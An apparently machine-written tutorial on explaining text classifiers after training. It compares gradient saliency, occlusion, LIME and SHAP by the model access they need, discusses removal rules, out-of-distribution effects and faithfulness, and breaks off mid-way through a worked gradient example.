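# Explaining text classifiers after training: gradient saliency, LIME, SHAP and the access each needs

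## What is being explained, and what black-box and white-box access mean

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Many current classifiers are neural networks, which calculate the label using millions of numbers called weights. A training procedure sets these weights from labelled examples. The weights determine every output, but a person reading them would learn almost nothing about why the classifier marked a given email as spam.

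A post-hoc explanation of a text classifier is computed after training, without changing the model. It is usually an attribution, which gives each word a number for its contribution to one output. Gradient saliency, LIME and SHAP are the best-known ways of computing attributions, and they differ in the access they require. Gradient saliency measures how much the output changes in response to tiny changes in the input, which requires access to the model's internals, called white-box access. LIME and the common versions of SHAP require only black-box access, because the user just sends altered copies of the text to the model and compares the outputs.

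### From text to label

*Behind the pipeline*, a tutorial from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, shows the actual numbers at each stage between a text and its label. Its example runs a small sentiment classifier on the text "I've been waiting for a HuggingFace course my whole life."

1. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and swaps each for an integer from a fixed vocabulary. This sentence becomes 16 integers. "HuggingFace" takes up two of them, and two more mark the start and end of the text.
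2. The embedding layer replaces each integer with an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the token.
3. The following layers combine these vectors, so that each comes to depend on the surrounding words, and put out 768 numbers per token.
4. A small final part, the head, reduces all this to one raw score per class, called a logit: −1.5607 for NEGATIVE and 1.6123 for POSITIVE.
5. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which for POSITIVE gives 5.014 / (5.014 + 0.210) = 0.9598.
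6. The program reports the class with the higher probability, POSITIVE, as the label.

The integers that represent tokens in the first step cannot change by a small amount, since no token lies between number 1045 and number 1046. Embeddings can, so gradient methods work on them. The final label omits most of the information in the model's output. If deleting one word lowered the probability of POSITIVE from 0.96 to 0.60, the label would still be POSITIVE, and only someone who could see the probabilities would notice the word's effect.

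An attribution explains a single number from this chain, such as the logit for POSITIVE. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the classifier as a function *f* that takes an input *x* with *d* features and returns one real number. The attribution is a list of *d* numbers that divides the credit for *f*(*x*) among the features. A classifier with five classes has five such lists for every text, one per class. Sarpong and Commey warn against reading the numbers as causal effects, because most methods measure association relative to a chosen reference.

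### Post-hoc and built-in explanations

The alternative to explaining a finished model is to build one whose structure shows how it reaches its outputs. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) call this the intrinsic approach in their survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, and others call it "interpretable by design". The simplest case is a linear model that adds up one fixed weight per word. A more elaborate one is the Neural Modular Network, which answers a question about a passage by first producing a short, readable program, such as find-max-num(filter(find())). Only the program is readable, though, and how the network produced it is as obscure as in any other network.

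Post-hoc methods are practical because they work on a model that is already in use, for example after it makes a harmful mistake, and they cannot lower its accuracy. Designs with built-in interpretability tend to suit only one task, and Madsen and colleagues note that industry rarely attempts them. Critics object that post-hoc explanations may be false, and one prominent critic, Rudin, has argued for models that are interpretable from the start. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, reply that inherent interpretability is also a claim that has to be verified. Their example is attention, the part of many language models that weighs tokens against one another. Researchers treated attention weights as explanations until several studies cast doubt on them. By this argument, both approaches need evidence that their explanations are accurate.

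Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, and a global explanation covers the whole model. Madsen and colleagues add a class explanation, which covers everything the model does with one label. Gradient saliency, LIME and SHAP are all local in their basic form. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, connect scope to two kinds of trust: trusting a single prediction enough to act on it, and trusting a model enough to deploy it. A word that matters in one text may matter little across the model, so one local explanation is not enough to decide whether to trust the model. They propose showing people a selection of explained predictions, chosen to represent the model's behaviour.

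### Two uses of "white-box"

Some authors use "white-box" for models that are interpretable by design. Madsen and colleagues report this usage and find it slightly misleading, since often only part of such a model is transparent. The documentation of ELI5, a software library for explanations, also uses the term "white-box classifiers".

Work on auditing uses "white-box" to describe a person's access to a system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines white-box access as full access to a system, including its weights, its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes for a given input), its gradients, and the ability to train it further. A model can be white-box in the sense of being easy to understand without being open to this kind of access. For example, a ten-word linear model behind a web form is a white-box model, but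 outsiders have only black-box access to it. The reverse is also possible, since a researcher has white-box access to a very large network on their own disk even though the network is opaque. Below, "white-box" always refers to access.

### Levels of access

For text classifiers it helps to split access more finely, into five levels.

**Label only.** *Label Forensics* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers on the web that return only a label, often with no documentation. Scoring words is hard with this level of access, because changing a word has a visible effect only if it flips the label. Anchors, a method from the inventors of LIME, is better suited to this case. It looks for a short list of words that usually keep the label the same, however the rest of the text changes. *Label Forensics* instead explains what each label means, by collecting sentences that the classifier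 reliably puts under that label.

A user who can read probabilities or logits can measure how much each change to the text shifts the output. LIME and Kernel SHAP, the best-known general version of SHAP, rely on this. Ribeiro and colleagues allow a yes-or-no output in their definition of LIME, but according to its documentation, the LIME software takes a function that returns probabilities.

A gradient gives the rate at which a model's output changes as each number in the input changes. Computing it requires running the calculation backwards through the model, which must be differentiable. Neural networks generally meet this requirement, but random forests, which combine many decision trees, do not. A model's owner can grant access to gradients while keeping the weights private. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces that let an auditor run white-box procedures on a model without being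 able to copy it.

Some methods trace the output score back through the network layer by layer, so they need access to all of its weights and activations.

**Knowledge of the architecture** means knowing which kinds of layer the network has and in what order. Attention weights exist only in models with attention layers, and layer-by-layer methods need a rule for each kind of layer. This level does not always come after the others, because a developer may publish a model's architecture but keep its weights secret. The architecture alone is not enough to compute an explanation.

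Writers disagree about whether black-box access includes probabilities. Researchers who design explanation methods usually count a returned probability as ordinary output, and so call LIME a black-box method. Casper and colleagues put sampling probabilities under "grey-box" access, an intermediate category, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) does the same with logits and log-probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" differently, to mean having logs, prompts and configuration without the model's internals. A statement that a method "needs only black-box access" therefore leaves unclear whether labels are enough.

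Madsen and colleagues sort methods into columns by the information they use. "Black-box" methods only run the model. "Dataset" methods also use its training and validation texts. "Gradient" methods compute gradients, and "embeddings" methods use the model's table of word vectors. "White-box" methods may use every weight and operation but do not depend on a particular architecture, whereas "model-specific" methods do. The table below shows these columns beside the five levels. The survey lists no word-scoring methods under "embeddings" or "white-box".

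| Method | Access needed | Column in Madsen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | Label only | Dataset |
| LIME | Probabilities (labels in principle) | Dataset |
| Kernel SHAP | Probabilities or logits | Black-box |
| Gradient saliency, gradient times input | Gradients | Gradient |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | Gradient |
| Gradient SHAP | Gradients | Not listed |
| Linear SHAP | Weights of a linear model | Not listed |
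| Deep SHAP | Weights, activations and architecture | Not listed |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Weights, activations and architecture | Not listed |
| Attention weights | Activations and architecture | Model-specific |

The survey's classification of LIME and SHAP is debatable. It lists LIME under "dataset", but the procedure Ribeiro and colleagues published for text makes altered copies by dropping words from the text being explained, and needs no training data. It lists Kernel SHAP under "black-box", but Kernel SHAP is defined using an average over the values a missing feature might have taken, and estimating that average normally requires a sample of data. A user who replaces missing words with a mask token doesn't need the sample. The access a method needs therefore depends partly on how the user removes words.

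SHAP has several rows because the name covers a family of methods. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines SHAP values using the Shapley value, a word's average contribution over all orders in which the words could be added. Computing these values exactly is rarely feasible, so the paper describes two approximations that work for any model and four for particular types of model. SHAP's *API Reference* now lists Kernel, Partition and Permutation explainers alongside others for gradients, deep networks, linear models and decision trees. Knowing that someone explained a classifier "with SHAP" is therefore not enough to tell what access they had to it.

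More access gives a wider choice of methods, but it is less clear whether it gives better explanations. Casper and colleagues consider black-box explanations often unreliable, partly because a dishonest developer can build a model that produces misleading ones, and they count gradient methods among the advantages of white-box access. Sarpong and Commey describe failures in both white-box and black-box methods. A gradient can be close to zero for a feature that matters, and removing words can produce text unlike anything in the model's training data.

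### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, two qualities of an explanation that people often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process behind the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to people.

An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows the difference between a plausible explanation and a faithful one. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it labelled 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" is an implausible reason to label a post atheist, but it is very likely a faithful one, because the word appeared in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An explanation that highlighted "God"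 would have looked much more plausible but hidden the classifier's reliance on irrelevant words.

An explanation's usefulness does not show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions by trusting the sensible-looking highlights, even though these carry no information about how the classifier works. Agreement with human annotators has the same weakness. *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI* (Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues, 2025) scores methods partly on "human-reasoning agreement", which measures plausibility by matching the highest-scoring words against the words that people marked as important. A faithful explanation of a classifier that relies on "Posting" should score badly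 on this metric.

An explanation short enough to read has to leave something out, so it cannot be perfectly faithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. That degree is hard to measure because nobody can observe the model's reasons directly and compare them with the explanation. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

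### What people want explanations for

Debugging is the most straightforward use. Developers usually have every level of access, and a faithful explanation can reveal a fault that accuracy figures don't show, even if the explanation is messy. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. A model trained on it would score well in testing and fail in a hospital, but a list of influential features with the ID near the top would reveal the problem.

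Auditors often have to work without internal access. Casper and colleagues found that outside audits of proprietary systems had mostly relied on queries alone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, because queries yield concrete evidence about the system being audited. Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful but want auditors to have internal access as well, and to state which access and methods they used. Some audits are compulsory, such as bias audits of automated hiring tools in New York City and checks of banks' models in many places.

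The third use is telling a person why a decision went against them. Madsen and colleagues cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as the most notable law behind a "right to explanation". The person affected normally has no access to the model and must rely on whatever the organisation running it chooses to compute and show. According to Casper and colleagues, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology stresses that such an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for the output, a property also called faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge has no way to tell, and the defendant bears the consequences.

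## Choosing the output, the text units and the stand-in for a removed word

Before running an explanation method, the user has to decide which number to explain and which pieces of the text to score. If the method removes words, as LIME and SHAP do, the user must also choose what to put in their place. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) defines a family of methods by how they remove features, which output they measure and how they summarise the effects. Explanation software usually has defaults for these choices, so users can easily make them without noticing.

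### The running example

In this invented example, a sentiment classifier reads the review "not bad film". The table shows the probability it assigns to "positive" for the full review and for every version made by deleting one or more words. Later sections use the same numbers to compare methods.

| Words left | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| not bad film | 0.80 |
| not bad | 0.80 |
| not film | 0.40 |
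| bad film | 0.10 |
| not | 0.40 |
| bad | 0.10 |
| film | 0.50 |
| none | 0.50 |

"Film" never changes the probability. "Not" and "bad" each lower it when they appear without the other, but together they raise it to 0.80. The full text scores 0.30 higher than the empty one, and it isn't obvious how to divide that increase between two words that produce it only together.

### Removing one word at a time

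Occlusion is the simplest removal method. It scores word *i* as *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *i*), the output for the full text minus the output with that word removed:

- not: 0.80 − 0.10 = +0.70
- bad: 0.80 − 0.40 = +0.40
- film: 0.80 − 0.80 = 0

The name comes from image classification. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered different parts of an image with a grey square and monitored the classifier's output to see whether the classifier was locating the object or relying on the surroundings. The idea is older than the name. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) discusses methods from 2008 that vary one feature at a time. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) applied the idea to words in neural text models. Other authors call it "leave-one-out".

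Li and colleagues also used it to find the causes of errors. A negative score means that the classifier does better without the word. One of their lowest scores was for "skip" in the positive review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", where a word that usually signals a bad film is part of the praise.

Occlusion needs *n* + 1 model calls for *n* words, one for the full text and one for each removal. A 300-word review takes 301 calls, which is fast with a small classifier but expensive with a large model behind a paid API. Black-box access is enough if the model returns a probability or logit.

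The three scores in the example add up to 1.10, although the output for the full text is only 0.30 higher than for the empty text. Removing "not" breaks up the phrase and also leaves "bad", which lowers the output on its own, so the score for "not" is more than twice the total rise. Occlusion scores are therefore not shares of the prediction, and a chart that presents them as percentages of it is wrong.

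Redundant words cause the opposite error. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate it with the logical expression "1 OR 1", which is true if either value is 1. Hiding either value alone doesn't change the result, so both look irrelevant when values are hidden one at a time. In a review that contains both "superb" and "wonderful", either word may be enough for a confident "positive", and then both score close to zero. Typically, the result is a confident prediction with no high-scoring words. Removing both words together would reveal their effect, but a user who doesn't know which words overlap would have to try every combination, and *n* words have 2ⁿ of them. Shapley values, which a later section covers, use all of these combinations.

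### Which output to explain

Probabilities are easy to read, but they change little near 0 and 1. A word that raises the probability from 0.99 to 0.999 scores only 0.009, although it cuts the chance of the other label tenfold. The log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), have no upper or lower limit, and the same word scores 2.31 on that scale. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) measures the effect of every removal in log-odds for text classifiers, using logarithms to base 2.

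In the running example, "not" scores 3.58 and "bad" scores 1.79 in natural log-odds, a ratio of 2 instead of the 1.75 found with probabilities. With two classes, switching from probabilities to log-odds keeps the occlusion scores in the same order, because a class's log-odds rise whenever its probability does. The switch can change the order in methods that average over many altered texts.

An attribution for a single logit can credit a word that has no effect on the probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so if deleting a word lowers every logit by 1, the probabilities stay the same, but the word still scores +1. Subtracting another class's logit removes this effect. With two classes, the difference equals the log-odds. In the Hugging Face example, it is 1.6123 − (−1.5607) = 3.173, which is also ln(0.9598 / 0.0402). With more classes, the difference shows why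 the classifier preferred one label to another, such as "complaint" rather than "question". The user has to choose which label to compare against, and a word that supports both labels equally scores zero.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) found that, among gradient methods on two-class tasks, using probabilities instead of logits made a clear difference only for Integrated Gradients. This is consistent with how the gradients are calculated. Converting one logit to a probability multiplies every token's gradient by the same factor, which does not change their ranking. Integrated Gradients, however, averages gradients from many points where that factor differs.

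The user also has to choose which class to explain. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) reports that most studies explain the score of the top predicted class, and compares this with explaining the loss, which measures the model's error against the correct label. The correct label is useful for debugging but unknown for most texts in live use. When a two-class model is wrong, attributions for the correct and predicted labels have opposite signs, so if an explanation doesn't name its class, a reader may mistake every supporting word for an opposing one.

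### Tokens, words and longer units

People read words, but a tokenizer may split a rare word into several tokens, whose scores then have to be combined. If a method gives a word's three tokens scores of +0.3, +0.2 and −0.1, the sum is 0.4, the average 0.13 and the maximum 0.3. Summing suits methods that have completeness, because the word scores keep the same total as the token scores. Averaging can make a word look weak just because it was split into many tokens, and taking the maximum ignores tokens that count against the label.

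*Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the maximum when it compares token scores with words that people marked as important. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) tried both the sum and the maximum on much longer units, the worked examples in a language model's prompt, and found the same overall trend. That trend is across many prompts, so the choice between them may still matter for a single word in a single text.

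Methods that alter the text can avoid the problem by removing whole words or sentences. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores to get sentence scores, but notes that perturbation methods can remove an identified sentence directly.

Larger units can also fix occlusion's double counting. If "not bad" counts as one unit, removing it lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.50, so the phrase scores +0.30. "Film" scores 0, and the two scores add up to the actual rise. This method requires knowing which words belong together. Scoring sentences takes far fewer model calls than scoring words, and sentences are less likely to have near-zero scores in a long document, but a high-scoring sentence doesn't show which of its words mattered. Units that are too small tend to produce patchy highlighting, with the pieces of one word in different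 colours.

Some parts of the input should always stay in place. Bastings and colleagues never removed the tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) removes words only from the document in tasks that pair a document with a question, because the question defines the task.

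### What takes a removed word's place

Seven removal rules are in common use for text. The table shows what each would do with "bad" in "not bad film".

| Removal rule | What the classifier receives | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "not film" | Works through any text interface | Joins words that were apart, which can break the grammar or change the meaning |
| Mask token | A token that marks a hidden word | Keeps the other words in position | Usually absent from the classifier's own training; some models have none |
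| Unknown token | The token for words outside the vocabulary | May occur in the classifier's training | Rare when the tokenizer can split unfamiliar words into pieces |
| Padding token | Filler that makes short texts as long as others | Most models have one | Strange in the middle of a text |
| Zero vector | An embedding made up of zeros | Allows partial removal | Requires access to embeddings; zero may not be neutral |
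| Blocked attention | The original tokens, but none can draw on "bad" | Adds nothing foreign to the text | Requires control over the model's attention |
| Filled-in text | Likely words in place of "bad" | Reads naturally | Slow, and depends on a second model |

Deleting a word sometimes produces ordinary text. Removing "not" leaves "Bad film", which is normal English but expresses the opposite opinion. The +0.70 for "not" therefore comes from comparing two different reviews, rather than a review with the same review minus some information.

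The names of the rules can be misleading. Kim and colleagues call their comparison method "zero erasure", but it inserts the padding token, which is number zero in their vocabulary. Hase and colleagues use "zero vector" for an embedding whose numbers are all zero, which a padding token need not have. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) multiplies embeddings by values between zero and one, which can partially remove a token. This approach did not always work as intended in models that average over all tokens to reach a label, where a blanked position still counts towards the average.

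Mask tokens suit BERT, a widely used language model that learned by guessing hidden words. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses them in large language models and describes them as free of out-of-distribution artefacts, which is too optimistic for an ordinary classifier. Kim and colleagues did not test the mask token because it never appears while a classifier learns its task. Bastings and colleagues planted artificial words that determined the label and checked whether LIME ranked them first. The unknown token worked better than the mask token in almost all settings, and deletion did worse on average than either. Bastings and colleagues suspect that the unknown token did well because it had appeared in the classifiers' training on the task.

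Kim and colleagues proposed filled-in text because fixed stand-ins gave credit to trivial tokens. Their classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun." a probability of 0.979 for "positive". Replacing the second comma with padding lowered this to 0.890, as if the comma were evidence of a good film. Their alternative, input marginalization, works as follows:

1. Hide one token and have BERT estimate the probability of each possible replacement.
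2. Run the classifier on the text with each replacement whose probability is above 0.00001. BERT's full vocabulary has over 30,000 tokens, too many to try.
3. Average the classifier's outputs, weighting each by the probability of its replacement.
4. Subtract the log-odds of this average from the log-odds for the original text.

In 500 explanations, words that annotators had tagged as neutral scored 0.053 on average with this method and 0.175 with padding.

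*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) shows that Kim and colleagues' method can score a word close to zero whether or not the classifier relies on it. When "hot" is hidden in "hot air balloons", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the weighted average consists almost entirely of the original text. The score stayed near zero even when Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights. The problem affects many words, because BERT guessed the hidden word correctly between 49% and 65% of the time on their three datasets. They also showed that the test Kim and colleagues had used favoured the method, because the test and the method both filled gaps with BERT. In other tests, they found no evidence that the method was better than deleting the word.

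*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) applies the same averaging to prompts. The method uses the language model's own probabilities, so it needs no second model, and scores a token by the logarithm of how much more likely it makes the response. The formula has the weakness that Pham and colleagues identified, because a token's score must be near zero if the surrounding words nearly determine it.

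The choice of stand-in for a removed word also matters for Integrated Gradients, which needs a baseline input, and for faithfulness tests, which remove words too. It can therefore affect both the explanation and the result of testing it. In *ICE* (2026), changing the stand-in moved one score by 44 percentage points.

### Shortened texts as out-of-distribution inputs

A classifier learns from complete texts, so it may not respond sensibly to an out-of-distribution input such as a text with half the words missing. When removing a word changes the output, the word may have been important, or the unusual form of the remaining text may have caused the change.

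An unchanged output can also be misleading. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the word that seemed least important, as long as the model's answer stayed the same. The remaining words were mostly nonsense, though they should have been the essential ones. When "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to "did", a question-answering model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On SNLI, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, an average of 1.5 words of the second sentence remained. People shown the shortened questions did far worse than people shown the originals, scoring 32 rather than 81 on the question-answering task. People also showed almost no preference for the remaining words over words left by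 random deletion.

Feng and colleagues blamed overconfidence, since the models had not been trained to give low confidence on meaningless input. In some cases the importance scores were accurate and the problem was in the model. For the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the least important word was "Broncos", although the passage named two teams with different practice grounds. Occlusion would correctly give this word a low score. In other cases the scores were unstable. In one question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one unimportant word was removed.

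Those models predate BERT, but later models have the same distribution problem. Hase and colleagues explained more precisely why it matters for explanations. People take an attribution to reflect what the model learned from data, but the model's output on unfamiliar input depends heavily on accidents such as the random numbers that set its initial weights. If BERT is trained to classify single words by sentiment and then explained with the mask token, every explanation compares the output for a word with the output for a lone mask token, and the training data contained no information about that input. Earlier critics had made a different objection, that nobody can tell whether an output falls because information is missing or because the input is odd. Hase and colleagues reply that, for one finished model, the cause is clear, because someone replaced some words and the output changed.

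They then compared five removal rules on BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, using SNLI and SST-2, a set of film-review texts. They trained ten copies of each model on each task, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, and measured how far accuracy fell. It fell least with blocked attention and the mask token. Accuracy with the zero vector was up to 10.45 percentage points lower than with the mask token for BERT on SST-2, and accuracy with deletion was up to 4.72 points lower than with blocked attention for RoBERTa. Filled-in text reads most naturally, but its accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best rule. When most of a sentence is removed, BERT has little context for filling the gaps and may well produce a sentence with a different meaning.

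However, accuracy is an imperfect measure of whether an input is familiar. The models that Feng and colleagues studied would look robust by this measure because they kept their answers on nonsense. The two groups' remedies also have opposing aims. Feng and colleagues trained models to be uncertain about their reduced texts, which raised the average length of the reduced questions from 2.3 words to 5.0 without lowering accuracy. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training text with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed at random, and trained the model to give the original label anyway. This improved accuracy on shortened texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly erased the differences between removal rules, but lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points. Both remedies change the model, so neither helps someone who has to explain a classifier already in use.

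Pham and colleagues later measured how the damage depends on the number of missing words. They fine-tuned BERT classifiers on three tasks and compared deleting one token with LIME's usual procedure, which deletes about half the tokens.

| Task | Accuracy lost, one token deleted | Accuracy lost, about half deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 3.5 points | 16.4 points |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 4.9 points | 25.7 points |
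| Questions about long passages | 1.1 points | 17.9 points |

The distribution problem is therefore a weak objection to occlusion, which removes one word at a time, and a much stronger one to LIME and SHAP, which remove many. This may also explain why filled-in text did not improve on deletion for single words but gave LIME a small, consistent advantage in tests that retrained the classifier without the highest-scoring words. Filled-in text did not bring LIME's scores closer to human judgements. Deletion is a reasonable default for occlusion. For methods that remove many words, repeating the explanation with a second removal rule is worthwhile, because a score that depends on the rule is weak evidence about the classifier.

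One can also check the removal rule by running the classifier on a text with every word removed. If the classifier confidently returns one label, the rule itself is pushing the output toward that label, which biases every comparison with a heavily shortened text. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) corrects the model's outputs for this kind of bias without retraining, but the correction requires logits. Correcting the bias through interfaces that don't provide logits is still an open problem.

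## Gradient saliency and gradient times input

Gradient saliency needs no rule for removing words, because it leaves every word in place and measures only the effect of tiny changes to the embeddings. One gradient calculation scores all the tokens.

### One backward pass for all tokens

Let *x*ᵢ be the embedding of token *i*, a list of *d* numbers, and let *f* be the output to explain, such as the logit for "positive". The gradient for the token is

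*g*ᵢ = ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ

which is also a list of *d* numbers. If the seventh number in *g*ᵢ is 2, raising the seventh number of the embedding by 0.001 raises the logit by about 0.002.

A program could estimate the gradients by nudging one number at a time, but a 300-token review with 768 numbers per token would take over 230,000 runs of the classifier. Backpropagation, the procedure that also trains neural networks, needs only two passes:

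1. The forward pass runs the classifier on the text and stores each layer's intermediate results.
2. The backward pass starts at the logit and goes back through the layers. At each layer, it multiplies the gradient from the layer above by that layer's own rate of change. When it reaches the embeddings, it has a gradient for every token.

This works because all the gradients describe the same single output and share most of the calculation. Explaining a second class takes a second backward pass. Occlusion, by comparison, needs another forward pass for every word. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026), which presents gradient methods for language models, reports 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 seconds for the backward pass on one example.

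### From molecules and images to text

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) explained two-class predictions with the gradient of the positive class's probability. They tried this on a model that used counts of 142 molecular substructures to predict whether a compound causes mutations. Nine of the ten substructures already known to cause mutations had mostly positive gradients. The sign is easy to interpret here because a positive gradient means more of the substructure raises the predicted probability. When a classifier returned only labels, the researchers trained a second, smooth classifier to imitate it and took the gradients from the second one.

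Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to explain image classifiers. A linear classifier has the score *w*·*x* + *b*, so its weights *w* show how much each pixel matters. Near any one image, a linear function approximates a deep network's score, and the weights of that function are the gradient. Each pixel has three colour values, so they scored it by the largest absolute value among its three gradients.

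*Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas, 2014) brought the technique to text. It treats each word as a vector with one entry per vocabulary word, all 0 except for a 1 at the word itself. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the word's embedding, so the derivative for the entry that equals 1 is *g*ᵢ·*x*ᵢ, the gradient multiplied by the embedding and summed. Later authors call this score gradient times input. Denil and colleagues calculated it for the model's error against the opposite label and ignored the score's sign.

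They tested the scores by keeping only the top-scoring fifth of the sentences in each film review. A separate classifier labelled 82.84% of these extracts correctly, compared with 83.04% of the full reviews and 73.20% of extracts chosen at random. This is strong evidence that the method found sentences that express the reviewer's opinion, but weaker evidence that the original network relied on them, because a different classifier did the labelling.

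In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) used the gradient of the class score directly. They took the absolute value of every entry and displayed the result as a grid, with one row per word and one column per embedding dimension. Most users want a single number per word, so the columns have to be combined.

### Reducing a gradient to one number

The table shows four ways of doing this. The last column gives the result of each for an invented token with the gradient (0.6, −0.5, −0.1) and the embedding (1.0, 0.5, −1.0).

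| Score | Formula | Keeps a sign | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | Σ\|*g*ₖ\| | No | Largest effect if every number can move by the same tiny amount, up or down | 1.20 |
| L2 norm | √(Σ*g*ₖ²) | No | Largest effect of a tiny step of fixed length in any direction | 0.79 |
| Mean | (1/*d*) Σ*g*ₖ | Yes | Average effect of raising one number | 0.00 |
| Gradient times input | Σ*g*ₖ*x*ₖ | Yes | Estimated loss if the embedding shrank to zero | 0.45 |

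Simonyan and colleagues' choice of the largest absolute value is a further norm, L∞.

Norms don't show whether a word supports or opposes a class, as Madsen and colleagues point out, because absolute values and squares remove the signs. In a two-class model, the gradients of the two probabilities differ only in sign, so the L2 explanations of "positive" and "negative" are identical. In a mixed review, an L2 explanation may strongly highlight both "superb" and "awful", and the reader has to guess which class each word supported.

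The mean keeps a sign, but the sign has little meaning. Raising every number in an embedding by the same amount doesn't make a word more positive or more like any other word. Large positive and negative entries can also cancel, as in the example, where the token has a clear effect but a mean of zero. Bastings and colleagues found that the mean was far worse than either norm at locating planted words in BERT. They report that another group had rejected the L2 norm because it is unsigned and used the mean instead, citing *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020). That study rated gradient methods best overall.

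Gradient times input has a more useful sign. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) describe it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input became zero. A positive score means the output would fall, so the token supports the class. The method thus approximates occlusion that replaces a token's embedding with the zero vector, but takes less computation. To approximate occlusion with a mask token instead, the user can multiply the gradient by the token's embedding minus the mask token's embedding.

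Researchers disagree about whether multiplying by the input is justified. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) note that in a linear model, weight times input is exactly what each feature adds to the score, but that if an image stores black as 0, a black pixel always scores zero, even when the classifier is recognising a black ball. Madsen and colleagues report the objection that the input is not directly related to the model, so multiplying by it can make an explanation less faithful. In text, the problem is that the zero point of the embeddings is arbitrary. If a developer adds the same vector to every embedding and adjusts the next layer to subtract it, the classifier behaves exactly as before and its gradients stay the same, but the gradient-times-input scores change.

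Gradient times input has a further problem with Transformers, the attention-based networks that include BERT and most large language models. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) traces it to two kinds of layer. One is layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers it receives to a standard spread, so doubling them all leaves its output almost unchanged. The sum of the gradient-times-input scores measures the effect of scaling all the inputs by the same proportion, so the scores on the input side of the layer add up to almost zero, whatever their total on the output side. By the paper's formula, the total is multiplied by ε / (ε + variance), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, it shrinks about 100,000-fold.

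Attention layers also distort the total. Each of their outputs is a weighted average of tokens, but the weights also depend on the tokens. A token therefore affects the output both directly and through the weights, and the two effects do not simply add. As a remedy, Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and the rescaling factor as constants during the backward pass, then compute gradient times input as usual. This method requires only small changes to the network's code and is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which the next section covers.

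### Gradients for "not bad film"

In the running example, words are either present or absent. To take gradients, let *n* and *b* scale "not" and "bad" from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). This formula then gives all eight probabilities in the earlier table:

*f*(*n*, *b*) = 0.5 − 0.1*n* − 0.4*b* + 0.8*nb*

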